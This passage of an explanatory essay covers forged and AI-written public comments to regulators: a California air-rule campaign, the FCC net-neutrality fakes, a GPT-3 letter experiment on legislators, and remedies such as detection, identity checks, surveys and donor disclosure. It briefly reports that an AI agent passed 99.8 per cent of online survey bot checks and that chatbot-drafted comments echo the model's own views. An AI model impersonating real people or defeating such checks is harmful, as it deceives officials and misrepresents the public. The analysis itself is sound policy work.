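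We can infer very little about the other senders from these replies. If everyone who didn't reply was a genuine sender, 3 of the 172 emails were false, or about 2 per cent. If no one who didn't reply was genuine, 170 were false, or about 99 per cent. Across 20,000 emails, the number of false ones could be from about 350 to 19,800, even if staff had picked a representative sample.

Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers it to clients for personalising messages. It is also unclear who paid for the campaign and whether anyone broke the law. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced that 22 state and local officials wanted a formal investigation. None had begun by about March 2026, when Takemura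 was writing.

Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* quotes one member who voted no as saying his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". But the board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to win a majority, and nobody has shown that the emails changed any votes.

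The board had little reason to be impressed by the number of emails. Even if every email was genuine, the senders made up about one in 850 of the district's residents, and a paid campaign had sought them out.

Supporters of the rules then overstated the evidence against the comments. The Sierra Club's announcement called all 20,000 comments AI-generated. A coalition of local governments told state legislators that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the emails, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The actual number was three. Claims like these make it easy to dismiss all the opposition, including the two people who confirmed that they had written.

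### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Large broadband companies had funded a campaign to repeal net neutrality rules. Its organisers hired marketing firms that promised to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards. Most of those firms made up the responses instead, and the campaign produced about 8.5 million fake comments, many of them in real people's names. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used invented names to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality.

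We know far more about this case than the California one because the Attorney General could demand the firms' records, while the South Coast agency had to rely on people answering its emails.

The people who faked comments in 2017 did so without chatbots, and their methods were crude. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings article by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports that only 6 per cent of the comments were unique and that seven messages made up 38 per cent of the total. This repetition made it possible to filter them. In 2018 Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7 per cent of the roughly 800,000 remaining comments opposed repeal. His method would fail against AI, which can make every false comment unique.

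The FCC repealed the rules anyway. Its chairman had said that the substance of the comments mattered more than their number, so the fake comments on both sides may have affected only people's trust in the process.

The comments that people often call fake involve different wrongs. The student invented people, so his comments represented nobody except himself. The marketing firms used real people's names without their consent, which also harms those people. A resident of San Pablo, near San Francisco, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that a letter in his name to the local air regulator was a forgery. But someone who gets help with writing, then reads and sends the result, has made a real comment, even if AI wrote every word. The hard cases fall between using someone's name without consent and helping them write, such as when a person once ticked a box letting an advocacy group write on her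 behalf and has forgotten about it.

### Whether officials can tell

Kreps and Kriner ran an experiment on state legislators' offices in 2020. Students wrote letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, which the researchers used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

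Offices answered the AI-written emails almost as often as human-written ones, with a gap of about 2 percentage points. Reply rates did not clearly differ on gun control, health or education, but were about 4 points lower for AI emails on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A reply doesn't prove that staff believed a person had written the email, since some offices may answer everything. A few emails contained mistakes that revealed they were AI-written, including one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

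GPT-3 was weak by the standards of 2026, and current models would rarely make that mistake, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether AI raises the same points as real commenters. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and asked AI models how the proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched what people had said. The models' feedback was more general than the real comments and contained fewer citations and less personal experience.

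An experienced official might therefore notice that a batch of comments was oddly bland. But Spangher and colleagues didn't test whether officials could do this, and a dishonest campaigner would make the comments less bland by telling the model what to argue and giving it some local details.

### AI as an aid to participation

The teacher is unlikely to read a 200-page draft testing standard. A chatbot could help her find the parts about schools, understand them and turn her objections into a clear letter. AI companies already pay lawyers to do this. The California committee noted that such help from AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

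Hannah and Paul George, a British couple, built the AI service Objector after spending hundreds of hours on a planning dispute near their home. It scans a planning application, looks for grounds to object and drafts the letter. Experts warned that it could bring the planning system to a halt. Both sides have a point, because making it easier to object also gives officials more to read.

AI can also help agencies read comments. At least seven federal agencies report using it to analyse them, according to Spangher and colleagues. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. A good system could pick the software owner's email out of 20,000. But people generally can't tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions, so an agency that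 relied on AI to set aside an objection might struggle to explain that decision in court. Sorting comments into supporters and opponents also tempts officials to count them, which helps people who submit forged comments.

AI could also help officials reply. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises older experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI increased constituents' trust by making replies more personal. That trust would be misplaced if nobody had read the original letter.

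*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) proposes a system in which separate AI agents learn what each affected group wants, combine those preferences by a published method, and recommend a decision to the regulator. People could check whether the system had counted their views. Hofweber and colleagues expect this to increase legitimacy and compliance, but nobody has built such a system for regulation or tested how people would react when its decisions went against them. Campaigners could also feed it false preferences, so regulators would still need to know whose views it was counting.

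People who let a chatbot decide what to say in their comments may send the agency an opinion closer to the chatbot's than to their own. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, most models overlapped most with government commenters, sharing up to 68 per cent of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26 per cent. Asking the models to adopt different personas didn't solve the problem. A tool that began by asking people about their own experience would serve them better.

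### What the remedies cost

A California law signed on 30 September 2026 prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. This distinction between forgery and help is sensible, but the law bans forgery only when it is done with AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the same emails would not violate this law today, though they might violate others.

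The law also lets agencies use tools that detect AI. Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of machine detection at close to 90 per cent when they wrote, but a detector that accurate can still flag many human comments. Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of an agency's 20,000 comments, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. It would catch 1,800 of the AI comments but also flag 1,800 of the 18,000 that people wrote themselves. Half of the flagged comments would be human work, and many of the others might come from people like the teacher who had help.

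Identity checks address the real problem, which is whether a real person endorses the comment. An agency could email each commenter a confirmation link, provided that the commenter, not a campaign firm, controls the address. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes milder checks, such as asking for a postcode, and suggests that agencies could verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. Each extra step will deter some people, though, and some have good reasons to stay anonymous. An engineer who wants to warn the AI agency that her employer cheats on safety tests may stay silent if she has to prove who she is. Two civil liberties groups opposed the California bill partly because they feared that officials would have to question people to find out whether they had used AI.

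Officials can also **weigh arguments instead of counting comments**, as federal agencies are meant to do. Spangher and colleagues found that when a comment concerned a passage that an agency later rewrote, the agency had adopted the comment's wording about 11 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent for newly added passages. Similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, but it suggests that agencies respond to substance. Sending many identical complaints gains little under this approach, though large numbers of different ones still take up staff time.

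Weighing comments by the evidence they cite gives less influence to people without specialist knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), a study of comments on federal AI policy, found that individuals cited less evidence than any other group, even in comments of equal length. The approach needn't favour companies, since universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as much evidence as businesses did. But it gives little weight to a teacher who writes that a model frightens her, and an elected board may reasonably want to know how many people feel as she does.

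A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would normally measure public opinion to within about 3 percentage points, and a campaign can't add itself to the sample. Surveys and mini-publics, in which randomly chosen residents deliberate on an issue, both cost money, though, and people who aren't selected can't take part. Officials would also need to recruit by post or telephone, because the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could pass 99.8 per cent of the checks that online surveys use to catch inattentive or automated respondents.

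Finally, lawmakers could require **disclosure of who organised a campaign**. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group called the Bay Area Council paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) used lobbying records to show that Chevron had donated about $150,000 to the council in the quarter when the council was campaigning. The council wouldn't say what the money was for. Even so, officials who know who was behind the letters can treat them as one organised effort without checking each signature.

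Disclosure can expose donors to harassment, which is partly why the US Supreme Court in 1958 stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group. Lawmakers could require only organisations that deliver more than, say, 1,000 comments to name their largest donors. The rule would also have to cover environmental groups such as the Sierra Club.

An AI agency would do best to use comments to find arguments and surveys of randomly chosen people to measure opinion. Forgers would then gain little from sending 20,000 emails, and the agency could keep its identity checks light.

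### Comments on AI rules

It is unclear whether false comments have affected any rule on AI. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, but they were studying evidence in the comments and didn't test for AI authorship or false names. They set aside 10,452 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from the rest. Crude fake comments sent in bulk would probably be among those set aside, and the check for duplicates would miss fakes that were carefully varied.

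An agency that regulates AI should expect to be targeted with false comments, since the companies it regulates make the best writing tools. New York's new oversight office may face them early if the state proposes further rules under the RAISE Act. Before deciding, the office could contact a random sample of commenters, keep trying until most have answered, and publish the results. If 150 of 200 people replied and three denied writing their comments, between 1.5 and 26.5 per cent of the comments in that sample would be false. That range is still wide, but much more useful than the South Coast agency's 2 to 99 per cent.
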